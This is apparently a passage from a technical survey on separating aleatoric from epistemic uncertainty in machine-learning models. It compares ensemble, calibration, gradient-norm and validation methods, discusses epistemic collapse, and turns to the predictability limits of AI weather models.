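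Categories such as "vase" and "face" have no variance, and grades of a disease have one only if the steps between them are equal, an assumption that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) calls disputable. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, get round this by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If member i gives the class a probability pᵢ, then

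p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

For the members that assign probabilities of 95% and 5%, the total is 0.25, of which about 0.05 is aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic. Ignorance makes up 81% of the total by this measure, compared with 71% under the entropy split, so a percentage means little unless the investigator also names the measure.

The two measures differ most for unlikely classes. Suppose one pair of models assigns a class probabilities of 45% and 55%, and another pair assigns 1% and 11%. The gap is ten points and the epistemic variance is 0.0025 for both pairs, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.037 bits for the second. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) considers this a flaw in the entropy-based measure, because it holds that a measure of ignorance should depend on how spread out the predictions are, not on where they lie.

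In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) argue the opposite for cases where a rare class is the dangerous one. If the average probability of a disease is 1%, the variance can't exceed about 0.01, however much the models disagree. They therefore divide each class's variance by twice its average probability, which makes a given variance count fifty times as much at 1% as at 50%. The resulting scores, summed over the classes, approximate the mutual information. They tested the scores on retinal photographs, with a network referring the highest-scoring cases to a doctor. Using the score for the serious grades of disease lowered the risk of missing a serious case among those left to the network by 35% compared with mutual information and by 56% compared with variance. The approximation becomes poor when a few predictions lie far above the rest, so they also compute a figure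 that flags such cases.

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) largely resolve the dispute by deriving both splits from one formula. Using log loss in the formula gives the entropy split, and using squared error gives the variance split. An investigator should therefore use entropy if they estimated the error floor in bits, and variance if they estimated it as a squared error.

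### A network that predicts its own noise

An ensemble for numerical outcomes needs each member to state how noisy it expects the outcome to be. The standard way to get this is to give the network a second output. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used it to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. For each input x, the network outputs a prediction f(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises the average of

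(y − f(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x),

where y is the true value. Nobody has to label the data with the correct variance. A large σ² shrinks the first term, so the network pays less for its errors, but it increases the second term. If the squared error for some kind of input averages 4, the loss is 2.0 with σ² = 1, 1.2 with σ² = 4 and 2.3 with σ² = 100. The minimum is where σ² equals the average squared error. In practice the network outputs ln σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

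Kendall and Gal combined this output with Monte Carlo dropout, running each photograph through the network many times. They took the average σ² as the aleatoric part and the variance of the predictions f as the epistemic part. The extra output also made training less sensitive to wrong labels, because points with a high σ² have less influence on the loss. They argued that the aleatoric part matters more when there is plenty of data, because the data removes most of the ignorance, but that σ² alone can't identify inputs unlike anything in the training data.

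The weakness of the method follows from its loss. The average squared error near an input is

true noise variance + (average prediction error)²,

and σ² adjusts to the sum. A network that fits some region badly therefore reports the region as noisy, which is the error of taking ignorance for chance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed this with a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. After ten million training steps, the network still fitted part of the wave badly and gave that part a high variance. A network trained on plain squared error fitted the whole wave in 100,000 steps.

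Training doesn't correct the mistake because each point's pull on the prediction is its error divided by σ². Where the sine-wave network fits well, a typical error is 0.01 and σ² is 0.0001, so the pull is 100. Where the prediction is off by 0.1, σ² rises to about 0.0101 and the pull is about 10. The badly fitted points have ten times the error but a tenth of the pull, so the network keeps refining the points it already fits well. On a data set of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points the network had treated as noise were the most important ones, where objects interacted.

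To fix this, they multiply each point's loss by σ²ᵝ and treat this factor as a constant when computing the pull. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, with β = 1 the prediction trains as if on plain squared error, and β = 0.5 usually gave the best compromise. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) mostly did not encounter this training problem in its own experiments, but it lists two others. One is that the variance can overfit. A network that has memorised its training outcomes makes almost no errors on them, so σ² falls towards zero and the estimate no longer includes the real noise. The paper instead estimates the variance after training, from the network's internal representations. If the network is too simple to fit the pattern, no change to the loss can help, because the errors then look the same as noise.

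### Comparing two outcomes for the same input

A noisy process and a poorly understood one can produce identical data when each input has only one recorded outcome. Johnson and colleagues therefore train on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input, such as labels from two people who looked at the same picture. The model predicts one outcome, then is shown that outcome and predicts the other. Seeing the first outcome shouldn't change the prediction if the model's probabilities were already correct, so a change shows that the model was missing something about the input. The researchers compare this to letting a student peek at another student's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't know the material.

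For a coin known to be fair, the chance of a second head stays at 1/2 after a first head. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, it rises to 2/3. To turn this change into a measure of ignorance, Johnson and colleagues calculate

V = P(heads) × [P(second head | first head) − P(heads)].

For the unknown coin this is ½ × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of a bias spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total variance of a toss is 1/4, so a third of it is due to ignorance.

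| What the predictor knows | Chance of heads | After one head | V | Share due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Every bias is equally likely | 50% | 67% | 0.083 | 33% |
| The coin lands heads 90% or 10% of the time, equally likely | 50% | 82% | 0.16 | 64% |
| The coin has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 100% |

An image classifier with ten classes outputs a ten-by-ten table of probabilities for the pair of labels, and summing over one label gives the ordinary prediction. A language model can write one answer after the other. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss.

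The method's main attraction is a theorem showing that if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones, whatever the true process is. If V is 0.0001 for a group of predictions, at least 95% of them lie within 4.5 percentage points of the true probability. Unlike an ensemble, the method doesn't assume that the network can fit the pattern.

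Johnson and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. For their best pair-trained network, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares, summed over the classes, was 0.052, and the estimate from V was 0.054. An ensemble of eight networks had a gap of 0.053, but its estimate was only 0.014. When the researchers scrambled part of each picture and added classes to make the task harder, the ensemble's gap rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network had a gap of 0.150 and an estimate of 0.153. With so little data, the pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted and gave values of V below zero, so Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty during training to discourage negative values.

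### Higher-order calibration

Paired outcomes reveal the variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of outcomes. Its predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one, for example "half of these cases have a true probability of 0% and half of 100%". The predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all the inputs given the same mixture, the distribution of true probabilities matches that mixture.

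Their example is a model that gives each X-ray scan in a set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. As with the vases and faces, the scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. A second opinion on each scan can distinguish these cases, because two doctors judging independently will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

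Real sets often lie in between. If the doctors disagree on 20% of the scans, chance accounts for half that rate, or 0.10, of the total variance of 0.25, and the other 0.15 is ignorance. An investigator can do this for any existing classifier without retraining it:

1. Sort the inputs into groups to which the classifier gives about the same prediction.
2. Collect k independent outcomes for a sample of inputs in each group.
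3. Record the shares of the outcomes for each input, such as 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The collection of these shares is the new prediction for every input in the group.
4. Compute the aleatoric and epistemic parts from this collection, as for the members of an ensemble.

With small k, step 4 underestimates the aleatoric part, and the rate of disagreement is then the better guide.

By the theorem behind this, a higher-order calibrated predictor's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group. The theorem requires no assumption about the data-generating process, but it does not cover individual inputs. If a group contains both clear and ambiguous scans, the estimate for each will be the group's average. The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

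It also requires repeated outcomes for each input. Two are enough for the squared measure, but entropy needs more, and the worst-case error of the mixture shrinks only with the square root of k, the number of outcomes per input. The number of inputs needed also grows quickly with the number of classes and outcomes. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem gives a requirement of about 1,000 inputs per group with two classes and two outcomes per input. This rises to about 8,200 with ten classes and two outcomes, and to nearly 13 million with ten classes and ten outcomes.

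Those figures are sufficient but not necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues calibrated a classifier on half of CIFAR-10H, using 100 groups with an average of only 50 photographs each. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty still improved as k grew well beyond 2. The photographs with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views and close crops that people recognised easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous. Many events happen only once, however. A doctor can see whether a patient recovers, but can't observe a second, independent outcome for the same patient.

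### Estimates from a single pass

Training several copies of a large language model is too expensive for most investigators, and its developers rarely release the training data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate instead how much a prediction would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. Let p be the probability of an answer and g its gradient, the list of rates at which p changes with each parameter. For small changes in the parameters, the variance of p is approximately

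Var(p) ≈ gᵀ C g,

where C is a table of how uncertain each parameter is and how these uncertainties go together. For a model with billions of parameters, nobody can compute C. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all the parameters are equally uncertain and independent, which reduces the formula to a constant times ‖g‖², the sum of the squared rates. This is their epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). For an answer of several tokens, they first average the probabilities of the tokens. The calculation takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients in training.

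The assumption about C is crude, but estimating C from substitute data can be worse. In a test with a small language model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, estimating C from posts on a single subject produced estimates that were too low on that subject and ranked the test posts less accurately than the crude assumption did. Other tests compared ‖g‖² with slower, more exact calculations on small artificial problems. For classification, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.99, and it recovered to 0.87 in the largest network that could be checked this way, which had about a million parameters. When the task was to predict numbers from a curved relationship, the correlation was 0.81, while a method that estimated C reached 0.97. The method is intended for language models at least a thousand times larger than the million-parameter network.

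On a standard question set, the gradient method ran 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample several answers. But the constant in front of ‖g‖² is unknown and differs between models, so the method can rank one model's answers by ignorance but can't measure what share of the uncertainty on any of them is ignorance. Confidence also lowers the estimate directly, so a model that is confidently wrong will usually get a low score. For a yes-or-no answer from a standard output layer, g contains the factor p(1 − p), so raising p from 50% to 99% divides ‖g‖² by about 640 if nothing else changes.

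Gillis and Trappenberg review two other approaches that need little compute. One trains several small output layers on top of a single shared network and measures their disagreement, which misses any ignorance in the shared part. The other measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. They rate some of these distance methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Grünefeld and colleagues object that distance and ignorance are different, because a linear classifier can justifiably assign high confidence to a point far from all its training data if every line that fits the data puts the point on the same side.

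### Choosing a method

Investigators should use two independent outcomes per input if they can get them, because these allow the split between chance and ignorance to be checked directly against real outcomes. Otherwise, the best default is an ensemble of separately trained networks. If the outcomes are numerical, each network should also have an output that learns the noise level. Gradient norms suit models that are too large to retrain, if a ranking is enough.

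| Method | Cost | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of N networks | N training runs; N passes per prediction | One outcome per input | The networks disagree wherever they lack knowledge |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training run with dropout; dozens of passes | One outcome per input | Variants of one network cover the plausible alternatives |
| Learned-noise output (aleatoric part only) | One training run; one pass | One numerical outcome per input | The network fits the pattern, so its remaining errors are noise |
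| Paired outcomes | One training run; one or two passes | Two independent outcomes per input | The model is calibrated on pairs |
| Higher-order calibration | No retraining; one pass | k independent outcomes per input in a calibration sample | New inputs come from the same source as the sample |
| Several output layers on one network | Slightly more than one training run; one pass | One outcome per input | The shared part of the network is adequate |
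| Distance from the training data (epistemic part only) | One training run; one pass | The training inputs | Ignorance grows with distance |
| Gradient norm | No retraining; one forward and one backward pass | None, but access to the parameters | All parameters are equally and independently uncertain |

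## Checking whether the split can be trusted

A method can split a model's uncertainty into an estimate of chance and an estimate of ignorance that both look plausible but don't measure those things. Researchers could check this directly if they had many outcomes for the same input, but most data sets have only one, so they usually test the estimates indirectly. They deliberately add chance or ignorance to a problem and record which estimate changes, or they compare each estimate with something outside the model that it should track.

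### Adding label noise and removing training data

An investigator adds chance by giving random labels to some of the training pictures. More data can't make random labels predictable, so the aleatoric estimate should rise while the epistemic estimate stays the same. The investigator adds ignorance by training on fewer pictures. The labels are as reliable as before, so only the epistemic estimate should rise.

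In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) test whether each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. They retrained networks on 1% to 100% of the data to vary reducible uncertainty, and with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled to vary irreducible uncertainty. Checking only that each estimate rises when it should isn't enough, because total uncertainty rises in both experiments and would pass as a measure of either kind. They therefore correlated each estimate with the loss of accuracy in both experiments. Ideally, an estimate has a correlation of 1 in the experiment aimed at it and 0 in the other. Their score is the average distance from these four targets. A perfect method gets 0, and a method that reported total uncertainty under both names would get about 0.5.

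Across CIFAR-10 and three other data sets, ensembles averaged 0.43 with the entropy split and 0.59 with a version of Kendall and Gal's learned-noise output. The paper's 2026 revision also covers ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the entropy split scored 0.25.

| Estimate on ImageNet | Correlation with accuracy lost to label noise | Correlation with accuracy lost to missing data |
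|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 1.00 (target 1) | 0.95 in size (target 0) |
| Epistemic | 0.02 in size (target 0) | 0.97 (target 1) |

The epistemic estimate passes both tests. The aleatoric estimate fails one, because it also changes when the network has fewer pictures to learn from.

That failure may not be a fault, because a predictor that reasons perfectly about the untested coin would fail the same test. Its aleatoric estimate also rises as evenly split tosses come in. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) expected the estimate to approach the true value from below, but in three of their four tests it started high and fell. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues usually saw it rise, perhaps because they trained for longer on the smaller sets to avoid underfitting.

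The epistemic estimate should rise somewhat as noise grows, because noisy labels carry less information and a model trained on the same number of pictures has more left to learn. Wimmer and colleagues expected some rise for a similar reason, but in most of their tests the estimate stayed very low, even after they shrank the pictures to three pixels by three.

The data-removal check also works only if ignorance shrinks with more data of the same kind. In the case Young constructs, more of the same data doesn't reduce the ignorance, but a single observation collected in a different way would remove it. The check would produce a flat line there, wrongly suggesting that the uncertainty wasn't ignorance.

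A network's starting weights matter as much as the formula. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10. Measured ignorance was tiny, and each estimate changed strongly in the experiment meant to change the other, with absolute correlations of at least 0.90. The score was 0.55, slightly worse than reporting total uncertainty twice. Toure and Stephens independently found the same weakness. Their class-weighted measure reacted less to label noise than mutual information did when they trained a whole network by Bayesian methods, but both measures got much worse when they started from a pretrained network. Most large systems now start from pretrained weights, so results from small networks trained from scratch may make the method look more reliable than it is for those systems.

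### Comparing the estimates with human disagreement and unfamiliar pictures

Other checks need no retraining. If the split is right, people should disagree about the pictures with high aleatoric estimates, and pictures unlike the training data should get high epistemic estimates.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, rebuilt nineteen methods and tested eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve produce a set of predictions that the entropy formula can split. For all twelve, the estimates of chance and ignorance ranked the images in much the same order, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99 (1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated). On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve had correlations of at least 0.93. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate chance from ignorance.

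Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also scarce in ImageNet, so a model knows less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at 0.45 at most, but the figure is rough because they calculated it from the models' own epistemic estimates under a different formula. De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation can't prove failure, because if chance and ignorance go together in a data set, valid estimates of them must too. Their logic is right, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between 0.45 and 0.78. The two sets of results are compatible, because de Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole data sets. The average epistemic estimate may respond only to missing data even if the estimates for individual pictures still rise and fall with the aleatoric ones.

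Mucsányi and colleagues compared the estimates with how much people disagreed when labelling each ImageNet picture, and nearly every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception, a method based on distance from the training data, had no correlation with human disagreement but was the best at spotting corrupted pictures. They had tuned it on those corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruption became more severe. Still, pairing it with the uncertainty of an ordinary network gave two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, far lower than any formula achieved by splitting one set of predictions.

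Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, ran both comparisons on photographs of faces, each with ten votes on the emotion it showed. For an ensemble of five networks, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the voters' disagreement. The epistemic estimate, which ideally would be uncorrelated with it, had 0.59. The epistemic estimate was higher for a picture with the worst corruption than for a normal one about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Even this weak separation was useful, because a system that rejected pictures with high epistemic estimates kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous but normal faces as one using a single score, at the same rate of rejecting corrupted pictures.

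Corrupted pictures test more than ignorance, though, because blurring a face or covering its centre also destroys information. That raises the error floor, so the aleatoric estimate should rise too. A clear picture of something new is a better test. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them random polygons. Both estimates rose for an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic one rose for a *Laplace approximation*, which generates variants of a single trained network.

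### Objections to the entropy split itself

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the entropy split on principle. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and show that mutual information, the measure the split uses, lacks several. For example, ignorance should be greatest when every bias of a coin is equally likely, but mutual information is highest for the trick coin with two heads or two tails, about which the predictor knows much more. Mutual information also depends on where the possible biases lie, not only on how widely they spread. Wimmer and colleagues and *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* both count this as a flaw.

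Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) and aleatoric uncertainty (chance) should add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on a scale with the same maximum, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even when the learner is predicting a perfectly random coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

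Toure and Stephens defend the dependence on location, which keeps their own measure from overlooking rare classes. Alamri and colleagues reject starting from desirable properties, arguing that the measures follow from the choice of loss.

Mutual information correctly measures the average reduction in uncertainty from learning the coin's true bias, which is a narrower quantity than ignorance. But the objection still matters in practice. When a predictor has seen no tosses, the split already attributes 72% of the predictor's uncertainty to chance, so anyone who reads the epistemic part as "how little it knows" will think the predictor is better informed than it is.

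### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. Suppose five models all forecast a river level of 2.0 metres in conditions where the true average is 2.6 metres and the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecasts are identical, so the epistemic variance is zero. The noise variance each model learns includes the squared error, which brings it to 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. The split counts all of this as chance, although a better model would remove 97% of it.

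Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman produced this failure with an artificial curve in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. The curve oscillates quickly with hardly any noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Their networks didn't follow the oscillations because regularisation, which limits overfitting, pushed them towards a smoother curve. As a result, the ensemble's estimate of chance on the left was far too high, and its estimate of ignorance was very low.

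They divide the expected squared error into four parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance from the data sample + variance from the training run.

Only the noise is aleatoric. An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the same data, so disagreement among its members reflects only variation from the training process. To see how much this leaves out, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh data sets from the artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. The resulting predictions varied more than those within a ten-network ensemble. Training each member on a different resample of one data set also underestimated this variation.

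The bias is harder to recover, because computing it requires the true probabilities. Alamri and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own formula, which includes a bias term alongside the aleatoric and epistemic ones. Nobody can calculate that bias term from the model alone. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately on held-out data. "Fundamentally incomplete" is a fair description of methods that use only the spread of a model's own predictions. The paired-outcome method of Johnson and colleagues can avoid the problem, because it tests the model against a second real outcome.

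### Epistemic collapse

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that separately trained copies of a large network disagreed less than copies of a small one. One would expect the opposite, since a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying the networks' width and the number of training pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ignorance as measured by this disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training pictures, where they had expected a peak. Measuring ignorance with Monte Carlo dropout gave a similar result.

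In that hole, the CIFAR-10 networks had lower epistemic estimates for photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than for the classes they knew. Using those estimates to detect unfamiliar pictures would have been worse than guessing. The problem did not show up in accuracy, because the larger networks were, if anything, more accurate.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation that starts from a case where collapse is certain. If each network's probability of heads is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the disagreement among single networks is 0.28 bits. If the networks are then put into groups of ten and each group's average is treated as one prediction, the averages lie near 50% and the disagreement among them is only 0.024 bits, even though no network has learned anything. The other 0.25 bits remain as disagreement within the groups, which comparing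 group averages can't detect.

Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, the measured ignorance about house numbers shrank and detection slowly got worse. He then proposed that a wide network similarly averages over many internal parts that would disagree if separated. To test this, he searched a single wide network trained on digits for ten sub-networks that each fitted the training data but differed as much as possible. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. As Kirsch acknowledges, this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The search rewarded difference, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

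In September 2026, Christensen and colleagues identified another cause in the arithmetic of small ensembles. Suppose five networks classify a picture as a cat or a dog. Four are certain it is a cat, and the fifth gives "dog" a probability s. The average probability of "dog" is s/5, so

total = H(s/5), aleatoric = H(s)/5,

and the epistemic part is the difference.

| Fifth network's probability of "dog" | Total (bits) | Due to chance | Due to ignorance | Share due to ignorance |
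|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 22% |

Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the last column gives the largest share of the total uncertainty that the formula can attribute to ignorance for five networks with that total. When five confident networks have only 0.021 bits of total uncertainty, the formula can't attribute more than 22% of it to ignorance, whatever the networks know. For N networks at this limit, the aleatoric part is at most log(2)/N, which is 1/N bits, so the limit restricts only confident predictions and weakens as the ensemble grows. With more than two classes, the limit is a conjecture that their simulations support.

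They tested the idea on EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. They trained these on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST and used the other three as unfamiliar pictures. Both estimates fell as the networks grew, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which pushes them towards the boundary, although Christensen and colleagues stress that this isn't the only cause of collapse.

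The aleatoric estimate fell as the networks got larger, even though the amount of chance in the pictures doesn't depend on network size. Either the small networks' estimates included some uncertainty that came from ignorance rather than chance, or the large networks were overconfident.

### A fault of the measure or of the model?

An epistemic share of 20% is usually interpreted to mean that the model classifies the other 80% of its uncertainty as chance. Larger models therefore appear to classify ignorance as chance, the opposite of mistaking irreducible randomness for a gap they can close. Anyone who used these estimates to decide where to collect data would stop too early.

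But an investigator computes the share from the model's outputs, and that computation can be wrong even when the model is fine. The clearest case is Kirsch's 24 classifiers, where regrouping changed the measured ignorance without changing any network, so the fault lay entirely in the measure. The EfficientNet results also suggest a faulty measure. As the epistemic share fell, the networks became more accurate and the estimates got better at picking out unfamiliar classes. Detection should have got worse if the larger networks had stopped responding differently to unfamiliar pictures. The aleatoric estimate was often the better detector of the two, which suggests that the networks still responded differently but the measure counted the difference as aleatoric. Some of the fall may even be correct, since a more accurate network has less left to learn.

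The river forecast is different because the models themselves are wrong, and regrouping their predictions would not reveal it. Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks trained on few pictures are harder to classify. Their epistemic estimate failed badly, but the detection test used only that estimate, so the networks' total uncertainty might still have distinguished house numbers from familiar pictures. Showing that a model itself is at fault requires evidence that doesn't depend on the split, such as how much its errors shrink with more data or what the model does when it could look something up.

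### Larger ensembles and separate signals

The simplest remedy for collapse is a larger ensemble. In the cat-and-dog example, with the total held at 0.021 bits, going from five networks to twenty raises the maximum epistemic share from 22% to 42%. Christensen and colleagues found that the share rose with the number of networks, even after they corrected for the bias of small ensembles, and that detection of unfamiliar classes improved. However, each extra network requires another training run, and adding networks doesn't help if they all share the same blind spot, because they will still agree.

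Another remedy is to take the two estimates from different sources instead of splitting one set of predictions. The pair with a correlation of 0.15 was obtained this way. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) built a text classifier that does this. A *credal* method gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one, for instance a 60% to 80% chance that a restaurant review praises the food. Here the range runs from the lowest to the highest prediction of five small output modules attached to one language model. The variance among the modules' predictions is the epistemic estimate. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, and this prediction is the aleatoric estimate.

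Mukherjee and colleagues argue that their aleatoric and epistemic estimates can't become the same measure because they depend on different parameters. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate from one version of their method had a rank correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.25 with the classifier's errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble.

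The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The aleatoric output was trained on annotator disagreement, so its high score mainly shows that disagreement is learnable. Estimates from different parameters can also be closely correlated, and because the modules share one language model, they may all miss the same thing. The approach is promising where annotator disagreement is available for training, but it doesn't solve shared bias.

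Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the division into chance and ignorance as "meaningful and indispensable". According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, they argue that the problems come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks, not from the distinction itself. Sale and Hüllermeier also co-wrote the 2022 critique with Wimmer, but the two positions are consistent because the distinction can be sound even if mutual information measures it poorly.

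## Testing AI weather models against the limit of predictability

Most of the checks on image classifiers relied on noise that researchers had added or on several people labelling the same picture. Weather allows a different check, because physicists have argued since the 1960s that forecasts can't reach beyond a certain horizon, however good the instruments. If they are right, day-to-day weather a month ahead is a matter of chance for anyone who measures the atmosphere with any error, and researchers can test whether an AI weather model's forecasts reflect that.

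### Two kinds of chaos

Ordinary chaos sets no such horizon. In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a system of three equations in which any small error in the starting state eventually ruins the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every τ days. An initial error e₀ then reaches a size E, at which the forecast is useless, after

T = τ log₂(E / e₀)

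days. With a doubling time of one day, an initial error of one thousandth of E gives 10 useful days, and an initial error of one millionth gives 20. Every further thousandfold improvement adds another ten days, without end. The pinball follows the same rule, since each fivefold gain in precision adds a bounce.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed a stronger limit for fluids that move on many scales at once. Two nearly identical states would come to differ as much as two randomly chosen ones within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Errors grow faster at smaller scales. In a 1972 talk, which Palmer (2024) recounts in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within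 it double sooner, and errors in the eddies within the clouds sooner still. The eddies disturb the clouds, which disturb the cyclone. The talk's title asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz meant this second kind of chaos, in which smaller initial errors grow faster, but popular accounts apply the term *butterfly effect* to the 1963 equations.

Palmer uses a simple sum to explain why this gives a finite horizon. The best global models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose such a model, given perfect observations, can forecast cyclones for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the error at the old smallest scale but leaves errors at a smaller one. If those grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of 7 days. The next halving adds a quarter of 7 days, and so on:

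7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

| Width of the boxes | Useful days if every halving adds 3.5 days | Useful days if each halving adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 | 7 |
| 5 km | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 km | 14 | 12.3 |
| 1.25 km | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| 10 m | 42 | 13.99 |

The factor of one half simplifies the arithmetic. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. With that factor, the sum is 19 days instead of 14, which is still finite. The limit applies to any initial error greater than zero. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, strictly have such a limit.

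### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper and has a different basis. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, errors grow sevenfold in two weeks. This calculation describes ordinary chaos, and a smaller initial error would have given a longer range. Lorenz's 1969 model, which included the faster growth of errors at small scales, gave 16.8 days for the largest waves. The agreement between the two numbers probably helped make two weeks the accepted limit.

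Some estimates at the time were longer than the accepted two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes Lorenz's estimate of "perhaps three weeks" and an estimate of at least three weeks from Joseph Smagorinsky, another pioneer of computer forecasting.

The 1969 model was also crude. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection has been that it treats the atmosphere as a two-dimensional fluid. Shen and colleagues add that Lorenz's results don't show a constant factor from one scale to the next, and that whether the series has a finite sum depends on how one divides the scales. If the scales are evenly spaced in wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe), the terms fall only as n^(−2/3), and their sum grows without bound. A defender of the limit can answer that steps by a factor of two are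 the natural ones because errors pass mainly between eddies of similar size, but then the sum illustrates the limit without proving it.

Better evidence comes from simulations detailed enough to represent storm clouds. In those cited in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Physics models therefore agree more on whether a limit exists than on how long it is. An AI model with no limit contradicts them, though one with a limit of 17 days isn't necessarily wrong.

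### Shrinking the initial error to a thousandth

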